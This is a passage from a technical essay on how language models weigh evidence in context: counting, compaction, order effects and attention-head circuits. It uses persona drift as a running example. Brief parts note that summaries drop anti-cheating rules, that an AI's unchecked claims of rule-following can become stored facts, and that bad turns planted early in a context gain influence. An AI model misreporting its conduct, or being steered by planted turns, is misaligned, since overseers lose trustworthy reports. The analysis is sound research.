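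They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by blocking its attention to part of a 64-flip list. The model processed the whole list as usual, but it could not attend to the first 48 flips when processing the new flips and the question. The list's weight fell from 14.4 observations to 4.2, and its influence on the forecast before any new flips fell by a similar proportion. If the model had carried a count forward to the end of the list, hiding the earlier flips should have had little effect.

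Another test copied the internal activations at the end of a 64-flip list into the same positions of an 8-flip list. Qwen3.8-27B gave the short list the weight of about 2 observations both before and after the copying, compared with 21 for the long list. If the model stored a count at the end of the list, the copying should have increased the short list's weight.

The evidence from beliefs written directly into a model's activations is mixed. Sixteen flips undid such a belief in the two 8-billion-parameter models, as expected with no text to re-read, but Qwen3.8-27B kept it about as well as a belief based on a real list.

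A model can hold a count without using it, so "keep no count" may still be too strong. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small models how often a word appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, but a linear formula applied to its activations recovered the number of repeats almost perfectly for lists of 3 to 15 words. A component in a late layer overwrote the correct number, and disabling it changed the answer. Because each list repeated a single word, the formula may have picked up the length of the list rather than a count of the word. But length determines how much weight a list of coin flips should get, so the information might be present for short lists and still not affect the forecast.

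### Written counts

Reasoning before answering largely removed the problem. When Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B answered the next-toss question directly, a list of 64 flips was worth 17 to 30 observations and a summary was worth 16 to 107. When Li and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning first, both formats were worth 58 to 67.

In 94 to 99% of cases with new flips, the model's written reasoning added the old and new counts and calculated a single proportion from the total. This gave the old flips the right weight because they were counted as 64 flips. A written tally had the same effect in the letter-counting experiment.

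The remaining errors were mostly miscounts. For example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a list that contained 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. Qwen3.8-27B's written count and the true count led to different answers in 183 cases, and its final answer matched the written count in 179 of them.

Counting is also slow. The three models typically used about 1,900 to 11,100 tokens on each list of 64 flips and its 16 new ones, more than twice as many as they used on a summary.

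The proprietary models did much better, even with little or no visible reasoning. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol gave a list of 64 flips the weight of 67 observations under one question and 72 under the other, but it gave the summary too little weight, at 49 and 39. Gemini 4 Argon, also with reasoning switched off, was close to correct for both forms, at 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms the weight of 66 observations, but its reasoning cannot be switched off, and it typically used about 156 reasoning tokens even at the lowest setting.

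These figures come from ordinary replies rather than from the prompt format used for the nine open models. That difference does not explain the better results, because Qwen3-235B also gave ordinary replies and did badly, weighting the list as if it held 16 to 18 observations and the summary as if it held 44 to 103. Poor weighting is therefore not a general property of current language models, at least on coins. It is not possible to tell from the replies whether the proprietary models weigh the evidence correctly in a single step or do some hidden calculation first.

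### A good record in a memory summary

When a long-running AI agent's context is nearly full, the surrounding software often prompts the model to summarise its work and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Some systems also keep the most recent turns word for word, so the old evidence is summarised and the new evidence is written out, much as in the coin experiment.

Suppose a summary records 64 good turns, and five off-character turns follow in full. Under the uniform prior used before, the chance that the next turn is off-character should be 6/71, or 8.5%. If a model treated the summary as only 9 good turns, the lowest value among the nine models, its forecast would be about 38%. At 151, the highest value, it would be under 4%. GPT-6 Sol's lower figure of 39 would give 13%. Compaction could thus make a model give a good record too little weight or too much. Li and colleagues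 point out that no constant correction can fix an error that goes in both directions.

This example assumes the summary includes the number of good turns, but real summaries may leave it out. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted about one rule on average, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

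The timing of compaction made little difference to task scores for two models with million-token context windows. Salle and colleagues explain that agents can recover most lost details from their files, but the rules exist only in the context. A record of good conduct is usually also only in the context, so it may be as easy to lose as the rules.

Summaries can also change how reliable a statement appears. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of writing memories with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, claims that came from a tool or the assistant entered memory as if the user had endorsed them. On average, 26% of the unendorsed claims reached memory, and about two thirds of those gained authority they should not have had. In the same way, a chatbot's remark that it has followed every rule could become a stored fact that nobody has checked.

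Wording then affects how far a model trusts the memory. In small constructed tests, *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that two memory products turned tentative remarks into flat facts. In one case, a user mentioned that Alice had become an administrator, but she lost that role in a later session that was not passed to the memory system. An agent relying on the stored fact wrongly granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other. When the correction appeared in the same session, it granted none. In separate tests, models followed a flat statement far more readily than one with "probably", but the statement's source made little difference. A sentence such as "The assistant has behaved reliably" might therefore have a strong effect on a model after ten turns and no stronger effect after a thousand.

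Including the counts should help if the model calculates with them. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gives some support for this. It used games in which a model repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, and found that Qwen3-32B did better overall when given each option's average reward and number of tries than when given the full history.

The most direct evidence on personas is *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions. It found that compaction did not meaningfully reset or amplify a model's drift from its usual assistant persona. This finding concerns the content of the belief. A summary could leave a model's present behaviour unchanged and still alter how many bad turns it would take to change that behaviour.

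Evidence about conduct also differs from coin flips in ways that make w harder to interpret. Each flip is clearly H or T and counts as much as any other. In the earlier example with two personas, one slip outweighed about 78 good turns, so "worth 64 turns" would mean very different things for good turns and slips. Li and colleagues also used coins that mostly had between a 25% and 75% chance of heads, while slips in a good record are rare. A model has to recognise slips before it can count them, and it may be judging its own replies. A total also loses the order of the turns, as shuffling does.

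## The same evidence placed early or late

In the coin and letter experiments, models usually gave extra weight to the latest evidence. Several experiments from 2026 found the opposite, primacy bias, in tasks closer to ordinary reading, such as judging a hypothesis from a set of results or choosing between two documents that disagree. A model with either bias fails the reordering test, but one with primacy bias would give extra weight to the earliest parts of a chatbot's record rather than the latest.

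### Weighing, finding and choosing

"Position bias" can mean several things. Suppose a model reads ten witness statements about a burglary. If reordering the statements changes the probability it assigns to the suspect's guilt, order has changed the weight of the evidence. If a user asks what colour the getaway car was, and only one statement mentions it, position can affect whether the model finds that statement, but the model has no other evidence to weigh it against. If the model has to pick a culprit from a list of names, it may favour the name listed first whatever the statements contain. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) distinguishes this bias from a preference for certain positions in the input.

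Only the change in the probability of guilt directly measures how a model weights evidence. The best-known results, however, are about finding facts.

### Finding one fact in a long text

In 2023, researchers placed the one document that answered a question among others that did not, and varied its position in the model's input. Accuracy was highest when the document came at the beginning or end and lower when it came in between. This U-shaped pattern became known as the "lost in the middle" effect.

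Later studies did not always reproduce the dip in performance for facts in the middle of the input. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) measured input length as a share of the model's context window instead of in tokens. The dip was strongest when the input filled up to half the window. In longer inputs, the advantage of placing a fact at the beginning weakened, and models mostly did better the closer the fact was to the end. Position seemed to affect reasoning tasks largely through retrieval, because a model has to find a fact before it can reason from it.

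The effect has also shrunk as models have grown. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the useful document at five positions among 20. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Even a model unaffected by position would show some gap by chance. Twenty documents fill only a small part of a large model's context window, so these results may not hold for very long inputs.

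The curve is not always U-shaped. In *Lost at the End* (2026), models answered questions about images using retrieved passages, and they did best when the useful passage came first. In five of six setups with 20 passages, they did no better when it came last than when it was in the middle.

None of this shows that a model gives early evidence too much weight. A chatbot's next reply depends on the sum of the evidence from all the turns, not on finding one particular good turn. But a turn that the model fails to take in adds nothing to that sum. If the dip in the middle carried over to conversations, most of a long record of good turns would fall in the middle, where it would count least.

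### Asking during the evidence or after it

Whether people favour early or late evidence depends partly on when they give their judgement. A 1992 model by the psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn predicts that, in short and simple tasks, people favour early evidence if they judge once at the end and late evidence if they revise their judgement after every item. In complex tasks, it predicts that they favour late evidence either way.

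Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. People who judged after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution evidence came last and 48% when it came first. People who judged only after each complete set of four showed no reliable effect of order.

Participants also estimated how probable each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if not. Bayes' rule, applied to these estimates, predicted the step-by-step judgements fairly well, even though the final judgements depended on order. This suggests that order changed how strong each piece seemed more than how people combined the pieces. Under Bayes' rule, the total effect of the evidence must be the same in either order, although the strength of one piece can depend on what came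 before it. For example, a second fingerprint from the same door adds less than the first.

Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026), in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, asked whether query timing affects language models as it does people. In many of the models, it produced the opposite bias. If step-by-step judgement makes people favour late evidence, the simplest reading is that it makes these models favour early evidence. One possible reason is that a model's earlier answers stay in its context and make later answers more consistent with them, but this is conjecture.

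Cekinmez and colleagues also found stronger biases in newer models than in their predecessors, but at least one other experiment found the opposite. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part. They varied which part came first and whether the model rated the defendant's guilt only at the end or also after the first part. Order had a robust effect on GPT-4o's final ratings and a weaker one on GPT-5.2's. Asking for the extra rating also shifted GPT-4o's final rating, though not in the way it shifts people's. Prompts that stressed legal expertise or careful deliberation did not reliably remove either effect.

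Step-by-step questions can also lead to recency instead of primacy. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models chose repeatedly between two options and saw the payoffs after each choice. They mostly followed the latest outcome. In one task, two rounds after the better option had paid more, they chose it only 50 to 55% of the time, as if only the last round affected their choice. People drew on more of their earlier experience.

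When a model can stop gathering evidence, order can also change what it sees. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) shuffled the early findings in simulated medical examinations, and between 29.0 and 52.9% of final outcomes changed, depending on the model. Some models had submitted a diagnosis before reaching the later findings. Among the pairs of runs that received all the same early findings, most models held similar beliefs at that point in both orders, yet they still went on to disagree on 6.2 to 20.6% of outcomes. (One model, which usually stopped early, left too few such pairs to judge.)

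An ordinary chat is closer to the step-by-step procedure than to a single judgement at the end, because the model replies after each user message. When the judgement is about the model's own persona, its earlier replies are the evidence.

### One result moved through ten positions

The cleanest measurement of the effect of evidence order comes from Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain kind of cell, along with ten related experimental results. One result clearly supported the hypothesis, and the other nine were neutral and always came in the same order. They put the supporting result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10 and asked the model for the probability that the hypothesis was true. A model that ignored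 order would give the same answer all four times.

The table compares the belief when the supporting result came first with the average belief when it came later, over 768 hypotheses. Beliefs are in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. One deciban is about 0.23 nats. The last column gives the probability when the result comes first, assuming it would average out to 50% when the result comes later. Ibis0 refers to three models that Igoe and colleagues trained to state accurate probabilities.

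| Model | Effect of first place (decibans) | Probability instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 56% |
| Qwen3, answering directly | +0.69 | 54% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 51% |
| Ibis0, answering directly | +0.18 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48% |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | 48% |

Four of the seven models favoured the first position, but all four are versions of one network, Qwen3-30B-A3B, so they are much weaker evidence of a general tendency than four independent models would be. GPT-5.6-sol showed no detectable effect, and Claude Opus 5 slightly favoured later positions.

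Reasoning before answering lowered the primacy effect by about half a deciban in both the original Qwen3 and Ibis0. This removed most of the primacy in Qwen3 and turned a slight primacy in Ibis0 into a slight preference for later positions. The classifier, which outputs a number without generating text, had the largest bias even though its forecasts were the most accurate overall. A model can therefore predict well on average and still be sensitive to order, as Chlon and colleagues found with zeros and ones.

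Comparing only the first and last positions can miss an effect of order. When Ibis0 answered directly, the supporting result raised its belief about as much in the last position, 10, as in the first, but less in between.

These effects are much smaller than the models' other errors. When Qwen3 answered directly, its updates were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. Igoe and colleagues also paired a supporting result with an equally strong opposing one and checked whether their joint effect, averaged over both orders, equalled the sum of their separate effects. For Claude Opus 5, the typical discrepancy was 1.55 decibans, nearly six times its position effect. Some of this discrepancy may be justified, because two opposite results for the same gene can suggest that the measurement is unreliable, in which case their weights shouldn't simply add.

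This is also an easy test because the padding is neutral, so nothing in the context contradicts the supporting result. A long good record followed by off-character turns contains conflicting evidence.

### Two documents that disagree

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Gemma 4-e4b, one of Google's small open models, two documents that recommended different words, for example "Agile" and "Waterfall" as methods of running a project. The model had to choose between the two words.

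Simply swapping the documents isn't enough here, because the model may like one of the words for unrelated reasons. Fitch used four prompts for each pair, so that each word appeared first and second, and in the older and the newer document. Suppose the model prefers "Waterfall" by 1 nat whatever the documents contain, gives the newer document's word an advantage of 0.6 nats and gives the first document's word an advantage of 0.5. Its preferences for "Waterfall" in the four prompts are then 1.1, 2.1, 0.9 and −0.1 nats, so it chooses that word three times out of four. To isolate position, one adds the two preferences where "Waterfall" comes second, subtracts the two where it comes first, and divides by four:

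(1.1 − 0.1 − 2.1 − 0.9) / 4 = −0.5.

The liking for the word and the advantage of the newer document both cancel, and the negative sign indicates primacy.

Gemma favoured the first document in all ten conditions, which presented the same conflict and differed only in headers and phrasing. The effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 nats. For two otherwise equally attractive words, that is a 54% chance of choosing the first document's word at the low end and a 71% chance at the high end. Under the same kind of header, the primacy effect was larger on average when the two documents used identical sentences apart from the answer than when they used different ones (0.68 versus 0.51 nats with neutral headers). Presenting the sources as an official guideline and a fresh team update, in both the header and the text, mattered about four times as much as position.

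The study used only 13 word pairs and one small model, so it can't establish how common primacy is. But it shows that an effect measured with one template may be five times larger or smaller with another.

Other conflicts produce a recency bias. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models an image or a speech recording together with a written description that contradicted it, and told them to answer from the attachment. Putting the attachment last made the models follow it more often in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. When the text was unrelated to the question, the order changed the answers by at most 5.8 points, so order mattered mainly when the sources disagreed. Because the models had been told which source to follow, this is partly a failure to follow instructions rather than a misjudgement of evidence.

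With the images removed, swapping the positions of a correct description and a false one produced effects from −11.4 to +55.6 points across three models and two datasets. Positive figures mean that the correct text had more influence when it came last, so the results ranged from modest primacy to extreme recency. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that the effect of order varied considerably between models. Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did notably better when the correct evidence came before the conflicting evidence, while reasoning models such as o3-mini changed little.

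### What decides the direction

The placement of instructions can reverse the effect of the evidence's position. An earlier study of images and text found that models followed the image less when it came last. *Same Evidence, Different Judgments* traced this to the layout, in which the task instructions and a warning about the text moved with the text. In that layout, moving the image last reduced the share of answers that followed it by 28.6 points. With the same instructions and warning fixed at the top, moving the image last raised that share by 9.5 points.

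The placement of the question matters too, at least for retrieval. In *Mixing Matters* (2026), models of one type found a fact equally well at the beginning and in the middle when the question followed the documents. Repeating the question before and after the documents gave the beginning an advantage of about 10 points. Putting it only before them cut the end's advantage from 7 points to 1. These figures come from 200 exploratory questions, but like the other results, they suggest that nearness to the question is part of what looks like recency.

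In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its values elsewhere, either one at a time or all in a single reply. The two methods elicited different beliefs, even though the points were the same. In a further experiment, the researchers revealed the same points in different orders. The order could change the language models' final state, but not that of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for fitting curves.

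The evidence for the remaining candidates is thinner. The experiments that varied length as a share of the context window tested retrieval, so it is a guess that a longer conversation would shift weight from early evidence towards late evidence. Models clearly differ under identical prompts, but they differ in size, training and design all at once, so comparing them can't single out one cause. Some of the architectural causes can be studied inside a single model. The effect of the kind of task is even harder to isolate. Lists of coin flips often produced recency and pairs of documents often produced primacy, but these tasks also differ in length, wording and required output.

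A single number will probably not capture all this. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when an outside source proposes an answer to a model that already favours some answers over others. Their example is a calculator that gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is really 127. They describe the result with the formula

final log-odds = (1 + a) × earlier log-odds + effect of the new evidence.

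This has the same form as the discounted sum for two personas, with 1 + a in place of γ. A Bayesian has a = 0. A factor below 1 at each new message produces recency, while a factor above 1 would produce primacy by increasing the weight of early evidence at every step.

On arithmetic problems, the factor measured for an outside claim set against a model's own expectation was between 0.20 and 0.65 in every model. If this factor applied to each message in turn, evidence three messages old would keep at most 27% of its weight, and primacy would be impossible. Primacy does occur, so the factor does not seem to carry over to successive items in a context. A model that re-reads the whole context before each answer, as Li, Wu and colleagues proposed for coin flips, has no earlier belief for the factor to multiply.

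### A record under primacy

Under primacy, late slips would do less to outweigh an early good record, and early misconduct would keep its influence. The two personas from before slip on 0.1% and 5% of turns. Without position bias, a record of 200 good turns and three slips gives the bad persona a probability of 84% wherever the slips occur. If the last ten turns count half as much as the rest and the slips come at the end, their evidence against the good persona falls from 11.7 to 5.9 nats, and the bad persona's probability drops to about 2%. If the slips come at the start, they keep their full weight while some of the later good turns lose half of theirs, and the probability rises to 87%.

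The effect is much milder for a reader estimating a single rate of off-character turns. With 200 good turns and five off-character ones, halving the weight of the last ten turns gives a forecast of 1.7% if the five come last and 3.0% if they come first.

The biases measured with scientific evidence are also much smaller than a halving. Even if each of the three late slips lost 0.23 nats, the largest effect in the table above, the bad persona's probability would fall only from 84% to 73%. The text-only reversals in the image study would matter far more, but they went in both directions.

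Under primacy, good examples at the start of a context, such as the fourteen conversations that Marks and colleagues describe, would have more effect. Bad turns planted there would gain just as much. A few later good turns can repair the damage under recency, but this would be harder under primacy because the later turns would carry less weight than the bad ones.

Both biases break exchangeability, but their possible justifications differ. A possible changepoint justifies extra weight only for recent turns. A reader might favour early text because writers often put the most important point first. In conversations, early turns might also deserve more weight because of imitation. If a model tends to imitate its own earlier replies, its fiftieth polite reply is partly a copy of the first few and provides less independent evidence of a good persona. A Bayesian who knew this would discount later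 replies only to the extent that they imitate earlier ones, so a sudden off-character turn should keep its full weight.

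## Attention heads that favour and suppress the latest label

Whether a model favours early or late evidence depends on the model, the task and the prompt layout. This variation would make more sense if the bias were the sum of opposing influences inside the network. Researchers have found such influences in small models that learn to label sentences, where one group of components favours the latest demonstrations and another works against the latest label.

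### Heads, masks and encodings

A transformer processes text in layers and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Attention heads move information from one token's list to another's. A head computes a set of numbers called a query for the current token, and two more sets, a key and a value, for every token it can read. The better a token's key matches the query, the larger its share of the head's attention, and the shares add up to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the current token's list.

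Two design choices make attention depend on token position. The causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Positional encodings adjust the match between query and key, usually according to the distance between their tokens.

### One prompt through the network

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Andrew and William Gao traced how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without instruction tuning, label sentences. In a typical prompt, a complaint about a rude waiter has the label "bar", a remark about a gorgeous evening has the label "foo", and the last sentence has no label. The labels mean nothing in themselves, so the model has to learn the mapping from the prompt. They scored each model by its margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats.

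In the middle layers, about twenty heads copy the class of each sentence (complaint or compliment, say) into the label token after it. That token holds both the label and the class of its sentence. Later heads use the class as a key and the label as a value. To test this, Gao and Gao replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class and kept its label. Qwen's margin fell by 2.87 nats. When they kept the original prompt and inserted only the altered keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29, the margin fell by 2.35. A new sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08.

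At the end of the prompt, other heads compute the class of the new sentence. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare that class with the stored keys and copy the labels whose keys match. Heads in the last few layers help turn the result into probabilities.

The reader heads copy little unless some label has appeared twice. Otherwise, they put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, which serves as an attention sink, absorbing attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. An ideal learner that knew it was reading a labelled list would use the first demonstrations too, but most text contains no such list, so waiting for a repeat can be sensible. In small transformers that Gao and Gao trained from scratch, this dependence on repeats developed only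 when training penalised copying from prompts without them.

### Readers and brakes

The readers attend more to late positions. Their matching scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last, so the last label gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as an equally good match at the start. A single reader typically scores the right class only 0.2 to 0.4 nats higher than the wrong one, though the sharpest readers are much more selective. A late label of the wrong class can therefore get more of a typical reader's attention than an early label of the right class. Spread evenly over twelve demonstrations, the rise is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.93 to 0.96, which is closer to 1 than any factor that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin flips.

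About two dozen "brake" heads write against the label that came last. Gao and Gao chose the sets of readers and brakes on one group of prompts and removed them on another, replacing each head's output with its average. For comparison, they removed equally many random heads from the same layers. The table gives the change in margin with twelve demonstrations:

| Heads removed | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
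|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| 20 random heads | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads | +0.22 | +0.12 |

With the suppressing heads removed, Qwen preferred whichever label came last. But the average rise of 1.39 nats in the correct label's margin does not measure that recency bias. If the last label is correct on about half of the prompts, removing heads that only opposed the last label would raise the margin when that label was correct and lower it when it was wrong, so the average would change little. The large average rise suggests that these heads also hold back the correct label when it does not come last, which makes the model less confident as well as less biased.

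The balance depends on the number of demonstrations. With twelve, the heads that suppress the latest label roughly cancel the effect of those that favour late labels. With six, the suppressing heads outweigh the others and produce a bias against the latest label. Tan and colleagues found a similar anti-recency bias in Qwen2.5, and it also faded as demonstrations were added.

### Other models and fine-tuning

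In Llama, removing any single head in the upper layers changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats, but removing 24 suppressing heads together raised it by 1.90 nats. Gao and Gao explain that each head can add only a little to the answer, so a large effect takes many heads. They examined the suppressing heads' effect on order only in Qwen and SmolLM3, where three heads account for most of it. The Llama result therefore confirms that the model has suppressing heads, but not that they correct for recency.

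The materials were also artificial. In the twelve-demonstration prompt that Gao and Gao show, the "sentences" are strings of invented words whose endings, "-om" or "-ak", determine the label. However, the same heads also accounted for most of the labelling when the classes were meaningful, such as animals and food.

Readers and brakes appear in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some brakes also reduce the effect of a label's ordinary meaning. When Gao and Gao labelled sentences about animals "food" and sentences about food "animal", the average margin for the label that fitted the demonstrations was −0.03 nats in the smallest model and +1.05 nats in the largest. The brakes' total effect on word meaning rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 nats in the largest. The larger models thus gave the evidence in the prompt more weight relative to the prior meaning of the words.

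It is unclear how training produces the brakes. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen them, because recency bias lowers accuracy there. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on such prompts and another on prompts with few demonstrations. Removing the brakes then raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the first copy and 1.44 in the second, about the same as before fine-tuning. But removing the readers lowered the margin about three times as much as before in both copies. If the readers kept their preference for late labels, stronger readers with unchanged brakes could increase recency bias. Gao and Gao do not report whether this happened.

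### Balance instead of equal weights

A Bayesian who ignores order gives every demonstration the same weight, whereas Qwen gives late demonstrations more attention and then corrects for it. The two methods can agree on average and still differ on a particular prompt. This fits the earlier finding that reordering left the average margin unchanged but shifted the margin by more than a nat on half the prompts. The average margin with twelve demonstrations was 0.68 nats, so a shift of that size can reverse the answer.

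The unchanged average is weak evidence of neutrality. Suppose a model adds 1 nat to whichever label comes last. In a random order with equally many of each label, the last label is correct half the time, so the bias raises the margin as often as it lowers it, and shuffling would leave the average unchanged even though the bias is strong. Gao and Gao have better evidence, because they also compared margins according to the position of the last matching demonstration, with and without the brakes.

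Even on that comparison, an average can hide large errors. Suppose the heads that favour the last label raise it by 0.8 nats on every prompt, while the heads that suppress it lower it by 0.2 nats on half of the prompts and by 1.4 nats on the rest. The average effect is zero, but the label is 0.6 nats too high or too low on every prompt. Subtracting a constant, as contextual calibration does, would not help, but averaging predictions over several orderings of the same examples might.

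There is also little reason to expect the same balance between favouring and suppressing heads in a long conversation. The order effect already changes sign between six demonstrations and twelve, and these prompts contained equally many of each label, whereas a conversation might contain 200 good turns and 5 off-character ones. Off-character turns also do not end in a repeated label token, so it is unclear whether the suppressing heads would respond to them at all.

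### Attention as a count of labels

Yu and Ananiadou (2024) gave an earlier account of majority and recency bias, in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* They studied Llama-7B and GPT-J on five classification datasets with the labels "foo" and "bar". In each model they found twelve important heads, six for each label. Disabling the six for the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

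In their explanation of majority label bias, a label's influence depends on the total attention at all its positions, so removing one "foo" demonstration lowers the total for "foo" and raises the total for "bar". This is a reasonable way to estimate a base rate, but because attention shares add up to one, they convey the proportion of each label better than the count. Three positive reviews and one negative can produce the same shares as thirty and ten. Gao and Gao measured something similar in one of Qwen's reader heads, which gave the matching labels 18% of its attention when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine. If heads like this also process coin flips, that would help explain why a long list of flips often gets too little weight.

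Yu and Ananiadou attribute recency bias to positional encoding. Removing its effect from the twelve heads shifted attention from near labels to far ones. The standard deviation of accuracy across demonstration orders fell by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J, so most of the sensitivity to order remained. They suggest that some of it comes from earlier layers, where the last token gathers information unevenly from the demonstrations. They did not report heads that suppress the latest label, but their method would have missed such heads because it selected those that raise the probability of the predicted label.

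### One wrong demonstration among eight

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found that position also affects how much a single wrong demonstration lowers accuracy. They gave four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models a few sums with an unknown operator, or invented words to translate, and corrupted one demonstration. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58, and it still fell when there were seven correct demonstrations and only one wrong one. On the sums, when the corruption changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time.

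Bayes' rule gives less justification for favouring the wrong rule here than for favouring the bad persona in the two-persona case, because the bad persona also produces mostly good turns. Multiplication does not usually give the same results as addition, so each correct demonstration is as strong evidence against the wrong rule as the corrupted one is for it. If 10% of demonstrations are misprints, each demonstration provides about 2.2 nats of evidence, and seven correct demonstrations against one corrupted one give odds of more than 500,000 to one for the correct rule. A reader who thought the rule might vary from line to line could give the wrong rule a 20% chance of coming next, but should still rate the majority rule as more likely.

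Jiao and colleagues traced the failure to two kinds of attention head. Some in the early and middle layers attend heavily to particular positions and are highly sensitive to incorrect demonstrations there. Others in the late layers reduce their support for the correct rule. Disabling a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%.

### Early tokens and near tokens

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to derive position bias from the design of the transformer. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, they showed how a causal mask can favour early tokens even if no single head does. Suppose each of three tokens divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token is an equal mixture of all three. In the second layer, it averages tokens that already include earlier ones, so the mixture becomes 61% first token, 28% second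 and 11% third. After a third layer, the first token's share is 79%.

They proved that this share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text contains. The proof assumes bounded weights and a simplified network with one attention head per layer, no feed-forward layers and no residual connections. In real transformers, residual connections carry each token's own information past a layer.

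Positional encodings that penalise distance pull the other way. If the penalty is m nats per token, a token's attention in a single layer falls with distance x roughly as e^(−mx). But the more layers there are, the more routes information can take from a distant token. After t layers, the token's influence is proportional to

C(t + x, x) × e^(−mx),

where C(t + x, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from t + x. Influence peaks at a distance of about t/(e^m − 1). With 24 layers and a penalty of 0.1 nats per token, the peak is about 228 tokens back. More layers move it further back, and a stronger penalty moves it closer. Rotary encoding, which Llama and Qwen use, has a similar but weaker effect if the model relies on its slowly rotating components.

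MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* presented this work as the discovery of the underlying cause of position bias, but also noted that training data contribute. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, small networks developed a U-shaped accuracy curve only when the correct answers in training were concentrated at both ends of the sequence.

Real deep models do not collapse onto the first token, largely because they have residual connections, which the proof leaves out. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds them to the theory. If the three tokens above keep half of their own content at each layer, the third token's mixture after two layers is 32% first, 24% second and 44% third, which is already a U shape. With residual connections, whether collapse occurs depends on how much mixing accumulates over the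 layers. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, including them reduced the average discrepancy between predicted and measured influence by about 85%.

The U shape does not require training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found it in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, with or without rotary encoding, and it was still present after training. A similar pattern can also arise without attention. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that retrieval was weakest for material in the middle of the prompt in four transformers and in three state-space or recurrent models, which carry information forward in a running memory.

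These theories describe how strongly a token can affect the model's final state, not the weight of a piece of evidence. The sharpest reader heads in Qwen put about 35% of their attention on the first token because it serves as an attention sink, so a high influence for that token does not mean that the model overvalues the first demonstration.

### The claim that primacy is unavoidable

The proofs in *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) do not establish its much stronger claim that the causal mask makes primacy bias mathematically inevitable. If that claim were true, no training could produce a causally masked model that ignores order.

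The first step concerns the total attention that a position receives from itself and all later tokens. The paper states that this total always falls from one position to the next. For an earlier position j and a later position k, the difference has two parts:

(attention to j from tokens before k) + (attention to j minus attention to k, from token k onwards).

The proof keeps the first part and drops the second, which is valid only if the second part is zero, as it would be if later tokens attended equally to both positions. The paper's assumptions do not guarantee that. Suppose the second of three tokens gives 10% of its attention to the first token and 90% to itself, and the third gives 5% to the first, 90% to the second and 5% to itself. The three positions receive totals of 1.15, 1.80 and 0.05, so the second receives the most. The first position always receives more than the last because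 the first token can attend only to itself, but this is also true of a model that favours recent evidence.

The main theorem also relies on too broad a definition of primacy bias. The paper counts any difference between the results for a prompt and for its reverse, so a model with a pure recency bias would qualify. The proof is nearly circular, because it assumes that the output depends on position as well as content and concludes that some reordering must change the output.

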